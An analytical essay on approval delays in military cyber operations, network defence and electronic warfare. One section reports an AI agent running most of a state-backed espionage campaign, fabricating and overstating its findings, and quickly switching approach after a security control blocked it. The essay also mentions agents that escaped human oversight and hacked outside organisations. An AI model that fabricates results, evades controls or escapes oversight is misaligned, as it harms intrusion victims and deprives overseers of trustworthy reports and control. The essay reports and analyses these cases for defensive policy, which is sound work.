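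Neslony claims that the few dozen operator-developers can consistently achieve speed, control and intensity together. If true, this would refute Maschmeyer's trade-off, but the essay supports the claim with experience and no data. The timetable for Glowing Symphony supports the essay's broader diagnosis. The concept of operations appeared 130 days after the task force was created, so that much time would have passed even if every agency had agreed to it the same day.

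More recent evidence points to a shortage of capacity. On 22 September 2026, eight years after the delegation, Katie Sutton, the assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, said of cyber capabilities that "the demand far exceeds the supply we have" (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*). Neslony had written in May that commanders no longer asked for cyber support in urgent situations, because the campaign against Islamic State had taught them not to expect it. Both statements can be true if commanders often request support for planned operations but rarely for emergencies. Sutton's job is to expand the force, so she has a reason to stress the shortage, and easier approval may itself have encouraged more requests. Still, if approval were the main constraint, one would expect idle teams waiting for permission.

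A hypothetical example shows why the order of reforms matters. Suppose commanders request 30 operations a month, approvers can clear 20 and the teams can carry out 10. Doubling the approvers' pace would add nothing, because they already clear more operations than the teams can carry out. But approval also takes up staff time that could support operations. By Cyber Command's own account, the meetings and briefings in 2016 were extremely time-consuming for its staff and that of Task Force ARES. If a simpler procedure freed enough of those people to support two more operations a month, delegation would raise output by a fifth, even though no team had been idle.

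In August 2026 the White House memorandum *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) ordered another source of capacity, a programme under which vetted private companies can conduct surveillance and disruptive operations against foreign criminal groups. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every proposed operation and approve it in writing before a company acts, so the companies have no advance delegation. The directors may not approve operations likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force under international law.

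The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled-Crime* (2026), sees similarities between the memorandum and the review process under NSPM-13. The memorandum also calls for automation to streamline the programme where appropriate. If many companies join, waiting for the two directors' signatures could become the bottleneck. The 2016 files do not establish that approval was the bottleneck for Glowing Symphony.

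## AI-run intrusions and the speed of network defence

The operators who attacked Islamic State's network in 2016 typed their own commands, but an AI agent did most of that work in an espionage campaign that Anthropic noticed in mid-September 2025. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that plans a task and carries it out in many steps, using other software. This one was Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. The company spent the next ten days tracing the activity and banning accounts. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

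### Who decided what in the 2025 campaign

Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and started the agent, then approved each escalation: the move from reconnaissance to breaking in, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final selection of data to take. The agent worked alone between these approvals. At peak times it made several requests a second, too many for a person to have directed one by one.

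Anthropic gives times for two stages of the attack. The last column is calculated from them.

| Stage | Agent's work | Human review and approval | Review as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, testing and using a way in | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes | 3–4% |
| Extracting and sorting data | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes | 4–5% |

These minutes cover only the time people spent reviewing and deciding, not any wait before the review began. If the agent finished at two in the morning and the operator did not look until nine, the approval delay was seven hours. The review itself took very little of the attackers' time. At ten minutes of review for every four hours of agent work, one operator could keep about 25 intrusions going before any had to queue for review.

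The agent's main failing was that it often overstated its results and sometimes made them up. It reported credentials that did not work and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check all its findings, and Anthropic regarded this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The approval points therefore let the operators catch errors as well as stay in charge.

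Anthropic could observe only the use of its own product, and it estimated the 80 to 90% figure from request volumes and activity patterns. It also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that defenders should use more AI. Later cases are nevertheless consistent with its account. *AI agents are making security's breakout-time metric obsolete* (Columbus, 2026) reports that the security company CrowdStrike described four further attackers in October 2026, all of whom had used Claude Code. In a campaign against at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations, one agent chose the next task and another carried it out. When a security control blocked the first attempt in one network, the agent switched to a different approach 29 seconds later. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports an intrusion described by Unit 42, a threat research group, in which agents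 helped an attacker do weeks of work in under ten hours.

### How fast intruders move, and who measures it

The best-known measure of an intruder's speed is breakout time, which *Cyberattack Breakout in Just 27 Seconds?* (IBTimes UK) defines as the time between first access to a system and the move to other machines on the network. A defender who isolates the first machine within that time has only one machine to clean up. CrowdStrike (2026) put the average breakout time for criminal groups in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds. The company described the average as a 65% increase in speed over 2024, which implies a 2024 average of about 48 minutes.

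Criminals often specialise, with one group breaking into a network and a second group using the access for extortion. *M-Trends 2026*, a report by the Google-owned security firm Mandiant, found that the median time between the break-in and the hand-over to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026). The time fell because the first group now often installs the second group's software during the initial infection. Mandiant has also written that the hand-over "sometimes" takes less than 30 seconds, although a median of 22 seconds would mean that at least half of hand-overs do.

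| Interval | Latest figure | Earlier figure | Source of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| First access to another machine, criminal groups (average) | 29 minutes (2025) | about 48 minutes (2024) | Intrusions that CrowdStrike observed |
| Break-in to hand-over between criminal groups (median) | 22 seconds (2025) | over 8 hours (2022) | Mandiant's investigations |
| Break-in to detection, all cases (median) | 14 days (2025) | 11 days (2024) | Mandiant's investigations |
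| Break-in to detection, espionage (median) | 122 days (2025) | | Mandiant's investigations |

Both companies sell protection against intruders, and both count cases from their own work, which are not a random sample of all intrusions. The average breakout time is also biased because it leaves out intruders whom defenders stop on the first machine. It does not apply to spies, who may move slowly to avoid notice.

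AI explains only part of these figures. CrowdStrike linked the faster breakouts to AI, but Kutscher did not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI, and traced the vast majority to ordinary human and systemic failures. Sophos, another security company, found in *Nowhere, man* (2026) that AI had not fundamentally changed practical defence. The situation probably changed during 2026. Coker (2026) reported a warning from Microsoft in October that AI had cut the time attackers need after the first break-in to minutes. By November CrowdStrike was moving away from breakout time as a measure, and Columbus listed six possible replacements, including the time a defender needs to revoke an agent's access.

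### The defender's clock

When an alert comes in, defenders have to triage it (work out whether it is real and how serious it is), get permission to isolate a machine or shut down a service, and then make repairs. Many security teams used to aim for the "1-10-60" rule, which Hacklido's *The 29-Minute Breakout* (2026) gives as one minute to detect an intrusion, ten to investigate it and sixty to remedy it. A team that met the first two targets would know after eleven minutes that it had an intruder. If the intruder needed 29 minutes to break out, the team would have 18 left to get permission and isolate the machine. Repair would come too late to prevent the breakout, but it can wait once the machine is off the network.

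The first alert often comes very late. In 48% of the cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the organisation did not itself find the first evidence of the intrusion. Once an intruder has been inside for the median 14 days, waiting an hour for permission lengthens the stay by 0.3%. That hour can still allow serious damage if the intruder has just begun to encrypt files.

Organisations' own AI agents now make triage harder because, like intruders, they log in to systems and move data at odd hours. In its threat-hunting report, CrowdStrike (2026) found that activity by AI agents produced 2.5 times as many leads for its analysts as activity by people. Analysts with more leads need more time or more help. Kutscher advises treating routine malware alerts as signs that a second, more dangerous group is about to arrive, and cleaning up before it does, which amounts to acting on less evidence.

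An analyst who notices an intrusion at night may not have the authority to take a payroll server offline. The analyst then has to wake the system's owner, explain the problem and wait while the owner works out who else depends on the server. This is approval delay in the strict sense, and an organisation can avoid it for many actions by deciding in advance when analysts may take them.

**Repair.** The defender removes the intruder's software, replaces stolen passwords and closes the hole, usually by installing a patch (a correction to the faulty software). Attackers leave little time for this. In the first half of 2026, CrowdStrike found that when attack code for a flaw was publicly available, 88% of the exploitation it observed came within 48 hours of the code's release. Mandiant estimated that attackers began using a flaw on average seven days before a patch existed. Improving an organisation's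 approval procedure cannot speed up installation until there is a patch to install.

### Which defensive actions can have permission in advance

Most of these actions take place on the defender's own machines, so they rarely raise the questions about allies' servers and other agencies' sources that slowed the offensive operations of 2016. How easily the defender can reverse an action and how much harm it does in the meantime matter more.

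| Action | If the alert was false | Reasonable permission |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate one office laptop | One person loses an hour's work | Automatic |
| End one user's sessions and demand a new login | One person is briefly locked out | Automatic |
| Block traffic from an outside address | Some legitimate visitors cannot connect | Automatic, with an expiry time |
| Isolate the server that handles everyone's logins | The whole organisation stops work | Duty officer, under conditions set beforehand |
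| Shut down hospital records or a system directing aircraft | Patients or crews may come to harm | The person responsible for the service |
| Erase and rebuild a machine | Evidence and unsaved data are gone for good | A person, after copying the disk |
| Change software on every machine | A faulty change may stop them all | A person, in stages |

A calculation shows why the laptop and the hospital differ. Suppose that one alert in ten is real, that an analyst needs ten minutes to check each one, and that intruders take an average of 29 minutes to break out to another machine, with the random timing assumed in the first section's formula. Waiting for the analyst then lets about 29% of the real intruders break out. Isolating every suspect machine immediately prevents those breakouts, but cuts off nine uninfected machines for each infected one. Immediate isolation is therefore the better policy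 if a breakout does more than about 31 times as much harm as isolating an uninfected machine.

Losing an hour of one employee's time easily meets that condition when the attack could stop a company from working for a week. Shutting down a hospital's records system does not, because a false shutdown can do almost as much harm as the attack. With better detection, more actions can be automatic. For example, if half the alerts are real, the required ratio falls from 31 to about 3.4.

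Small reversible actions can add up to a large one. A rule that harmlessly isolates one laptop could isolate five thousand if a routine software change looks like an attack. Kallberg warns that attackers learn what triggers an automatic response, and intruders could go further by setting off the rule on purpose so that the defenders shut down their own network. Sensible limits would include a cap on how many machines the system may isolate in an hour and an expiry time after which a person has to confirm each isolation.

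The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) envisions "blue" agents that would find and contain breaches at machine speed, according to Futurescot. But *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, the centre's chief technology officer for architecture, warned in 2026 that such autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use* summarises joint guidance from Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which also warns that faults are harder to spot when an agent acts faster than people can review its actions.

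### Army Cyber Command's agents

Army Cyber Command, the U.S. Army's headquarters for cyber operations, is deciding task by task how much its AI agents may do alone. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington to build the agents, with nearly a dozen soldiers and civilians under a colonel. Each agent has the same job description as a human specialist. The task force began with a handful of roles, such as data engineer, and by October had planned an entire cyber protection team of agents.

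Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, described the procedure at an Army conference on 12 October 2026. According to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026), the agents first train and operate in a sandbox, a closed test environment. People check and retrain them, and over time let them into the Army's part of the Pentagon's network. The command bases its restrictions on what human operators have learned about working safely, and gradually relaxes them as an agent proves reliable. Agents from leading AI companies had recently escaped human oversight and hacked outside organisations, but Eubank said that none of the command's agents had strayed so far.

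A governance board inside the command decides whether an agent may go on to do a task unsupervised. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, quotes Eubank as saying that "all work right now is safeguarded human-in-the-loop". Every team of agents checked in with its human team daily. A daily check-in is not strictly human-in-the-loop if an agent takes thousands of actions between check-ins. The arrangement seems closer to approval between tasks, which is roughly where the Chinese group put its approvals in 2025, although the Army's agents have far stricter limits on what they may do between approvals.

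The board's permission delegates a kind of task to a machine in advance. This seems a sound way to divide the work, because the board has time to examine an agent's record when there is no intruder in the network. But a good record in routine work is weaker evidence of how the agent will behave when an enemy is trying to deceive it.

Eubank also said that an agent had finished in two days a job that took an analytics support officer six months. Eubank made the remark in a conference talk without describing the task, so it is weak evidence about agents in general. If it is even roughly right, a two-day review that would add about 1% to the officer's time would double the agent's. Approval can become the bottleneck because the rest of the work has become faster, even if reviewers work as quickly as before.

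Pressure to loosen the restrictions is likely to grow. *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026) reports that U.S. Cyber Command, the joint headquarters above the Army's, requested $5 million for AI in cyber operations in fiscal year 2026 and $138 million in 2027. The command said it needed the money to respond to threats faster than human operators can alone. One official there told Matishak that everyone was doing their own "home brew" version of AI, which makes it doubtful that a careful board in one headquarters sets the standard for the rest. Sutton was more cautious in her April testimony to Congress, *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton Assistant Secretary of War for Cyber Policy* (2026), where she described using AI to automate activities "in lower risk areas" and moving people to specialised work.

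### Delays that faster approval would not remove

In November 2026 the NCSC reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, and it published its advice in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). According to Martin, the centre found that none of the weaknesses were new, and that standard good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The weaknesses included a forgotten access key and an unprotected connection between programs. Such a mistake might once have gone unnoticed for years, but an agent can find it in minutes. The agents were noisy and so easy to detect, though the centre warned that future versions might be stealthier.

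If a forgotten key let the intruder in, a faster decision during the attack would have limited the damage, but removing the key the year before would have prevented it. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving such weaknesses in place. Slow approval may also contribute. Installing a patch often means taking a service offline, and a manager who keeps postponing the interruption causes months of delay that no incident log will record. In December, the NCSC warned more gravely in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation.

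Repair is slow for other reasons as well. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which uses its models to look for flaws in important software. The company keeps a public ledger of its findings in open-source programs, which volunteers often maintain. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security firm VulnCheck counted 37,966 findings in the ledger as of 2 November, of which 217 were marked "fixed". In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. Most of the findings had never reached maintainers. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) gives a fairer comparison by counting only reported flaws, of which 4,866 were still open and 217, or about 4%, had been fixed.

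Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that the ledger covers only the open-source part of the project and omits the patches that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own software. VulnCheck itself found 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, about twice the number marked as fixed, so the ledger probably understates the repairs. But the gap is too wide for record-keeping alone to explain.

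*Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (Anthropic, October 2026) places the bottleneck in checking. Anthropic's staff had been able to check by hand only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws. The rest are held up because too few people can tell a real flaw from a false one, and granting permission would not fix that shortage. Skipping the check would push the work onto the maintainers. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, received 34 reports from Anthropic's new scanning service. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities and rated six as minor, and the other nine were awaiting assessment when VulnCheck counted. Waiting also has a drawback, since other people may find the flaws while the reports sit in the queue. VulnCheck sees a sign of this in the ledger's duplicates, which rose from two to 1,670 in the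 same eight weeks.

AI can also write the patches, but people still have to check them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had two leading models of spring 2026 repair six serious and complex flaws under varying instructions. Few of the patches closed every known route of attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved, which was the standard for success. Some blocked one route and left others open, and some passed the tests without removing the cause. Newer models may do better, and six difficult flaws do not represent everyday ones, but a hurried reviewer would probably miss failures like these.

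### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 a faulty update to CrowdStrike's Falcon security software stopped millions of computers around the world. Falcon monitors for intruders from inside the core of the Windows operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. Customers could stay one or two versions behind on the program itself, but the small files it used to recognise newly observed attack techniques went to every customer at once, because they were meant to allow a quick response.

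CrowdStrike released one of these files at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. Microsoft estimated that the file crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines in those 78 minutes. That was less than 1% of the total, but it included computers at airlines, hospitals and banks. Delta Air Lines told investors it had cancelled about 7,000 flights in five days.

In its root cause analysis of August 2024, CrowdStrike found that the rules in the file could refer to 21 pieces of information, but the program on customers' machines supplied only 20. Earlier rules had accepted any value for the twenty-first, so the program never looked for it. When a new rule required a particular value, the program tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed.

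The file had passed CrowdStrike's automated validator before release, but the validator contained the same mistaken assumption as the file, that the program would supply 21 values. The company also relied on the record of earlier files of this type, which had worked without trouble since March. A person asked to approve the release might well have signed it on the same grounds. Running the file on a few ordinary Windows machines first would have exposed the fault within minutes.

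The update was also much harder to reverse than to send. CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to withdraw it, but computers that could not start could not download a correction. Technicians had to restart many of them in a limited mode and delete the file by hand, and six days passed before about 97% of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were back online. A change to software on every machine therefore belongs near the bottom of the table of defensive actions, even though each change is tiny.

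After the crashes, CrowdStrike made the program check the length of its list, corrected the validator and began releasing these files in stages. Each file now goes to a small group of machines first, and to larger groups only if those machines keep working. If the first group had been 1% of the machines that crashed, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. Most observed attacks on newly exposed flaws arrive within 48 hours, and a one-hour trial in the first group takes about 2% of that time. Customers can also now choose when and where to install the files, so an airline can update its office computers immediately and its flight operations computers later.

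## Permission to jam and the race to update electronic warfare systems

A fighter aircraft recognises enemy radars by comparing their signals with a stored library, which goes out of date much as CrowdStrike's detection files do. Electronic warfare units can lose time waiting for permission to transmit, or waiting for an update because their jammer cannot deal with the enemy's latest signal. Commanders can remove much of the wait for permission by delegating authority in advance, but updating a jammer takes engineers, data and sometimes new parts.

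### Who may authorise jamming

In a US operation, the authority to jam starts with the joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services involved. According to the U.S. Army's *Electromagnetic Warfare Techniques* (2023), this commander usually passes it down to the lowest level with knowledge of who is using the spectrum in the area, firm control of the jammer, and the ability to monitor and correct its transmissions. Subordinate commanders typically hold this authority within their own areas of operations, according to *FM 3-12* (2021), an Army manual on cyber operations and electronic warfare.

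Jamming therefore relies on advance delegation much more than cyber attack does. A brigade commander who has the authority to jam can let a specialist staff officer exercise it. The brigade also has technicians and spectrum managers, while a battalion has a single electronic warfare representative. A military lawyer checks planned jamming against the rules of engagement and considers how it would affect the host country's communications.

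Army corps and smaller formations have no offensive cyber teams of their own and must request them from a joint headquarters. The request form has three options for timing: less than 96 hours, 96 hours to 90 days, and more than 90 days. *Distinguishing Electromagnetic Attack from Offensive Cyberspace Actions* (Olson, Catudal and colleagues, 2024) attributes the stricter control of cyber attacks largely to risk. A jammer's power and line of sight usually confine its effects to one area, but an attack through a network can spread as far as the network reaches.

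Some actions fall between electronic warfare and cyber operations. A soldier can stop a drone by drowning out its control signal with noise, or by transmitting a valid disconnect command. Both methods use radio, but the second works through the drone's software. Olson and colleagues explain that how an action is labelled can determine who pays for it, who is responsible for it and who may authorise it. They consider a clean dividing line impractical and propose that commanders ask how an effect reaches its target, how far it spreads and how predictable it is.

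The overlap can also offer a way around slow approval. In C4ISRNET's *The Army's next question*, Ronald Pontius, then a senior civilian at Army Cyber Command, suggested in 2018 that units might achieve some local effects with electronic warfare and avoid the discussion about cyber authority. That saves time without loosening any rule, if a jammer is close enough to produce the effect.

### Protected frequencies

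Most limits on delegated authority are in the joint restricted frequency list, which has three categories. The communications staff compile the list from requests by other units and the intelligence staff.

| Category | What it covers | When friendly forces may jam it |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | Distress, safety and similar channels | Never deliberately, except for brief self-protection that a commander authorises in a crisis |
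| Protected | Friendly frequencies needed for a particular operation | When necessary, or after coordination with the unit using them |
| Guarded | Enemy frequencies that friendly intelligence is exploiting | After the commander has weighed the gain against the lost information |

The guarded category deals with the same conflict that delayed Operation Glowing Symphony, between collecting intelligence from a target and destroying it. In the Army's procedure, the commander settles the conflict, or the operations officer does under the commander's guidance. No other government department needs to agree, and the two sides often work in the same headquarters.

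The list needs constant updating because the protected and guarded frequencies change with the fighting. A crew using yesterday's list can have valid permission to jam and still block a friendly unit's communications. For security reasons, the ordinary radio instructions may also leave out frequencies used for intelligence, so the electronic warfare officer has to ask the intelligence staff about them.

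### Why jamming reaches friendly receivers

Jamming affects every receiver in reach that uses the same frequency, whichever side it belongs to. For two transmitters on the same frequency in open terrain with similar antennas, the ratio of jamming to wanted signal at the receiver is roughly

J/S = (P_J / P_S) × (d_S / d_J)²

P_J is the jammer's power and P_S the power of the wanted transmitter. Their distances from the receiver are d_J and d_S.

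Suppose a crew uses a 20-watt jammer against an enemy drone one kilometre away, whose pilot has a 1-watt transmitter five kilometres from the drone. The drone receives jamming 20 × 25 = 500 times as strong as its pilot's signal. A friendly drone on the same frequency, half a kilometre from the jammer and three kilometres from its own pilot's 1-watt transmitter, receives jamming 20 × 36 = 720 times as strong as its control signal, so the crew jams its own side's drone more heavily than the enemy's.

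In an example from the U.S. Army's manual, jamming cuts an enemy tank company off from its distant command post, but the tanks can still talk to one another because they are close together. Careless jamming could cut off a friendly company in the same way.

The jamming technique affects how many other users are disrupted. Spot jamming attacks one frequency and disrupts the fewest, but the crew must know which frequency the enemy uses. If the enemy's radio hops between frequencies, the crew may have to use barrage jamming, which covers a whole band at once. This spreads the power thinly, so the jammer generally has to be closer to its target. Good knowledge of the enemy's signals therefore reduces both the power required and the need for deconfliction. Other techniques include sweep jamming, which moves across a band at a set rate, and follower jamming, which stays silent until it detects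 a target's transmission.

A unit suffering interference can send a "stop jamming" request, which the staff check and pass on. Because jamming ends when the transmitter is switched off, a commander can reasonably let crews begin under standing limits and stop them if something goes wrong. But the unit needs a radio that still works to send the request, and any drone that crashed before the jamming stopped is still lost.

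### Requests that go beyond the brigade

A brigade has to ask for help if its own jammers cannot reach the target or its commander lacks authority to use a particular method. For jamming from an aircraft, the staff fill in the form used for airstrikes, with a supplement describing the signal. Each headquarters checks whether it can provide the support and passes the request up if it cannot, until one can or the highest refuses.

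The U.S. Army gives five possible reasons support may be unavailable: priorities, timing, capability, authorisation, and conflict with other electronic warfare needs. Only a lack of authorisation is clearly a matter of permission. If the only suitable aircraft is in maintenance, for example, faster approval would not make support available.

Planned flights go into an air tasking order that typically covers 24 hours and has a cut-off time for requests. Urgent requests draw on aircraft already in that order, sometimes a squadron on standby. The Army tells its officers that they cannot calculate how long an urgent request will take to coordinate. The delay matters because jamming lasts only while the transmitter is on and within range, often seconds or minutes, and it cannot help a strike aircraft that has already passed the enemy's radar.

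In 2017 the Army wanted commanders from platoon to corps to be able to call in jamming as readily as artillery, according to Breaking Defense's *Invisible Artillery*. The Army had got rid of almost all its means of disrupting enemy radio and radar after 1991 and did not expect new long-range jammers until 2023, so for much of that time many commanders had little jamming to authorise.

### What the exercises showed

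At the National Training Center in California, the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment plays the enemy against visiting brigades and actually jams their radios. Its officers said in Breaking Defense's *‘California jammin’* (2026) that even with copies of high-powered Russian systems, the regiment cannot completely shut down the visitors' communications. A new satellite radio is particularly hard to jam, and Army units plan four ways of communicating in case some fail.

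The backups are slower, however. Soldiers used to a live digital map have to use crackling voice calls or short text messages. Commanders fall behind events, and their units attack separately, so the regiment can defeat them one at a time. Although messages still get through, the jamming gives the regiment the initiative by slowing the visitors' decisions.

Lack of expertise made matters worse. Inexperienced drone operators did not know that an enemy could watch their video, and they left their own coordinates on the screen, so the regiment could aim a simulated strike at them. Infantry and tank officers often did not understand the weaknesses of their radios, while signals soldiers knew the radios but not how they fitted into the battle plan. Captain Jake Thomas, who leads the regiment's information warfare section, has fought eight to ten of these battles a year for seven years, and few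 officers in an ordinary brigade can get that much practice.

The regiment's commander, Colonel Kevin Black, credits junior leaders who switch to a backup network and carry on without waiting for approval. This is good evidence for letting junior leaders decide how to respond when they are jammed, but it does not concern permission to jam, and the officers gave no approval times. The regiment also has more jammers and drones than a typical brigade, so delegation explains only part of its success.

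Ivy Mass, a larger exercise in Colorado in May 2026, exposed a delay in recognizing jamming, before anyone could ask for permission to respond. Breaking Defense's *Inside the Army’s efforts to jam its own forces* describes how a team playing the enemy used a dozen high-powered jammers against the 4th Infantry Division. Partial jamming worked better than a complete blackout. Soldiers whose network merely slowed down assumed it was faulty, tried to repair it, and at first did not switch on the sensors that would have detected the jamming.

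Even brigade specialists who suspected jamming could not assess some of it, because their portable equipment worked poorly on certain frequencies. They needed the division's sensors to identify those signals. The soldiers also practised sending requests up to the division, which takes time. But in these cases, identification probably caused the longer delay, because soldiers who mistake jamming for a broken radio don't request a countermeasure.

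Permission is a clearer obstacle in training. Brigadier General Michael Kaloostian, who works on the Army's future command systems, said that many soldiers at Ivy Mass were facing electronic warfare for the first time. Domestic restrictions ruled out real GPS jamming there, so the organisers used devices that imitated it. Second Lieutenant Paige Bodine of the Michigan National Guard described another exercise in which jamming left the attackers unable to coordinate and a smaller force held its position. But a participant complained that a 1934 federal law made realistic practice difficult. Soldiers who are allowed to jam in war but rarely in training will take longer to recognise an attack and are more likely to jam their own side.

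### How a new signal gets into the library

If an enemy air-defence radar begins sending its pulses in a new pattern, an aircraft's warning receiver may misidentify the radar or miss it, and the jammer may use the wrong response. Correcting these errors is called reprogramming. The U.S. Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2026), a 2021 manual with a supplement for a fighter wing in South Korea, sets out the steps.

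The cycle begins when someone notices the change. Intelligence agencies collect signals, and software compares them with stored values and flags differences. Aircrews also report equipment that behaved oddly. The databases include American, foreign and commercial signals as well as enemy ones, because it is also dangerous if a receiver misidentifies a civilian transmitter as a missile radar.

Analysts then have to work out whether the new pattern is a real capability or, for example, a malfunctioning radar. The reprogramming centre can start work before they decide. It calculates and tests how the change affects each type of receiver and jammer, then agrees a response with the commands concerned. They may do nothing, change tactics, rewrite the data, alter the equipment or buy something new. The U.S. Army advises units to consider tactics first, because pilots can avoid a radar while engineers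 are still writing the software.

Next, the engineers build the new file and test it in a laboratory, and sometimes in flight. They also check that it works with the equipment that ground crews use to load and test aircraft systems. In an emergency, the Air Force sends out the new data after laboratory testing but before completing this last check, accepting a greater risk of trouble with the loading equipment in return for speed.

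Finally, the centre posts the file on a classified network. Before ground crews load it into each aircraft, the major command above the wing has to authorise it, and a local commander decides which software to load. The Air Force manual calls the major command's message "authorization, not direction". A command can also issue a standing authorisation that covers later updates, which removes one wait.

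### Times and targets

| Kind of update | Target time | Start of the clock | End of the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 24 hours | Validation of the required change | Centre releases the update |
| Urgent | 72 hours | Validation of the required change | Flying units receive it |
| Routine, 51st Fighter Wing | 120 days | Posting of the message about the update | All affected aircraft have it |
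| "Moonshot" for priority threats | 3 hours | Discovery of the problem | Fix goes back to the field |

The first three targets leave out the time before anyone notices the enemy's change, and the emergency target also leaves out the time to load the update. An update can therefore meet its 24-hour target weeks after the radar first used the new pattern. The 120 days for routine updates mostly reflect low urgency, because crews fit the loading around normal training and maintenance.

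The three-hour goal appears in DefenseScoop's *‘We can go faster’ on EW reprogramming* (2024). During the Cold War, reprogramming took weeks to months because a recording of the signal had to be sent to a laboratory and a fix sent back. Colonel Larry Fenner, who took over the Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing in July 2024, considered even three hours too slow. The wing was used to annual updates, but an exercise called Rapid Raven showed that it could go "pretty fast" in crisis mode, though Fenner gave no figure.

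A year later Fenner said that the wing had halved its reprogramming time in some cases, according to Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025). Without the starting times, outsiders can't tell whether that meant a cut from two days to one or from two months to one. Fenner's staff were also designing new jamming signals, with limited laboratory space. They took apart the enemy system that mattered most to a regional commander, worked out which signal would disrupt it, and tested how severe the disruption was.

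Most of Fenner's proposed remedies concern data and people. An aircraft's recordings have to reach the analysts over links that an enemy will try to cut, so Fenner was considering moving some reprogrammers out of fixed sites in the United States. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Air Force reactivated a squadron in April 2025 to respond faster to changes in the spectrum. Breaking Defense's *‘All about time’* (2025) describes an Army AI tool in development that would let deployed soldiers do some reprogramming. The U.S. Army's *Army researchers speed up delivery of electromagnetic warfare capabilities* (2025) describes software that moves a proven jamming technique to different hardware within hours. The software would save time adapting a technique to each device, but not inventing it.

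### Machine recognition of signals

Machine learning could shorten the first step, detecting and identifying a signal. The company DeepSig says its OmniSIG software can recognise hundreds of signal types, including commercial and tactical ones, and flag unfamiliar ones. This is the vendor's own claim, and the number of types does not measure accuracy. Software that is accurate in a laboratory may also become less accurate in a crowded spectrum where an enemy imitates friendly or civilian signals.

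The error rate matters because the software examines so many signals. If it checks 10,000 known signals an hour and wrongly flags 1% of them as new, analysts receive 100 false alarms an hour. If each takes three minutes to review, five analysts have to work without a break just to clear the false alarms. Such a system helps only if it also ranks its findings well enough for analysts to start with the important ones.

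Fenner looked at automation tools at a trade show in December 2024 and found many of them promising, but was "not sold yet", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*. At Ivy Mass eighteen months later, algorithms for telling jamming from an ordinary network fault were still in development. Recognizing jamming faster would help even a brigade that already had full authority to jam, but the brigade would still need a countermeasure.

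### The adaptation cycle in Ukraine

In the war in Ukraine, both sides keep changing their signals, and a weapon can lose most of its effectiveness within weeks. In March 2024 Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Congress that the GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shell hit its targets about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it. Six weeks later the figure was 6%, because Russian forces had adapted their jamming. Patt estimated that a new weapon is at its most effective for about two weeks before countermeasures appear. This is a rule of thumb, and some changes last much longer.

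Drone makers can adapt simply by moving the control link to a frequency that the enemy's jammers do not cover. The enemy then captures a drone or records its signal, builds or buys jammers for the new band, and distributes them along the front. The makers then change frequency again. A frequency may still work on one part of the front after it has stopped working on another, since the jammers do not arrive everywhere at once.

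Ukrainian units shortened their part of the cycle by setting up workshops near the front, where technicians change radios and software themselves. They also tell manufacturers directly which frequencies have stopped working. Since 2025 units have been able to earn points for confirmed hits and exchange them for equipment on Brave1, a government-backed online market, so a product that jamming has defeated soon loses its buyers. In 2024 Russia created Rubikon, a specialised drone organisation that fights, tests equipment and trains crews. With such links, an engineer can hear about a failure within a day.

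Olson and colleagues expect this cycle of measure and countermeasure to reach the lowest levels of an army, which makes a central laboratory a poor place to do all the work. Fenner draws a related lesson from Ukraine, that cheap, expendable systems can offset some of the most advanced ones. But the American aircraft systems are more complicated than a drone's radio, and a faulty update to a warning receiver can kill a pilot, while a Ukrainian workshop testing a new setting risks a drone that costs a few hundred dollars.

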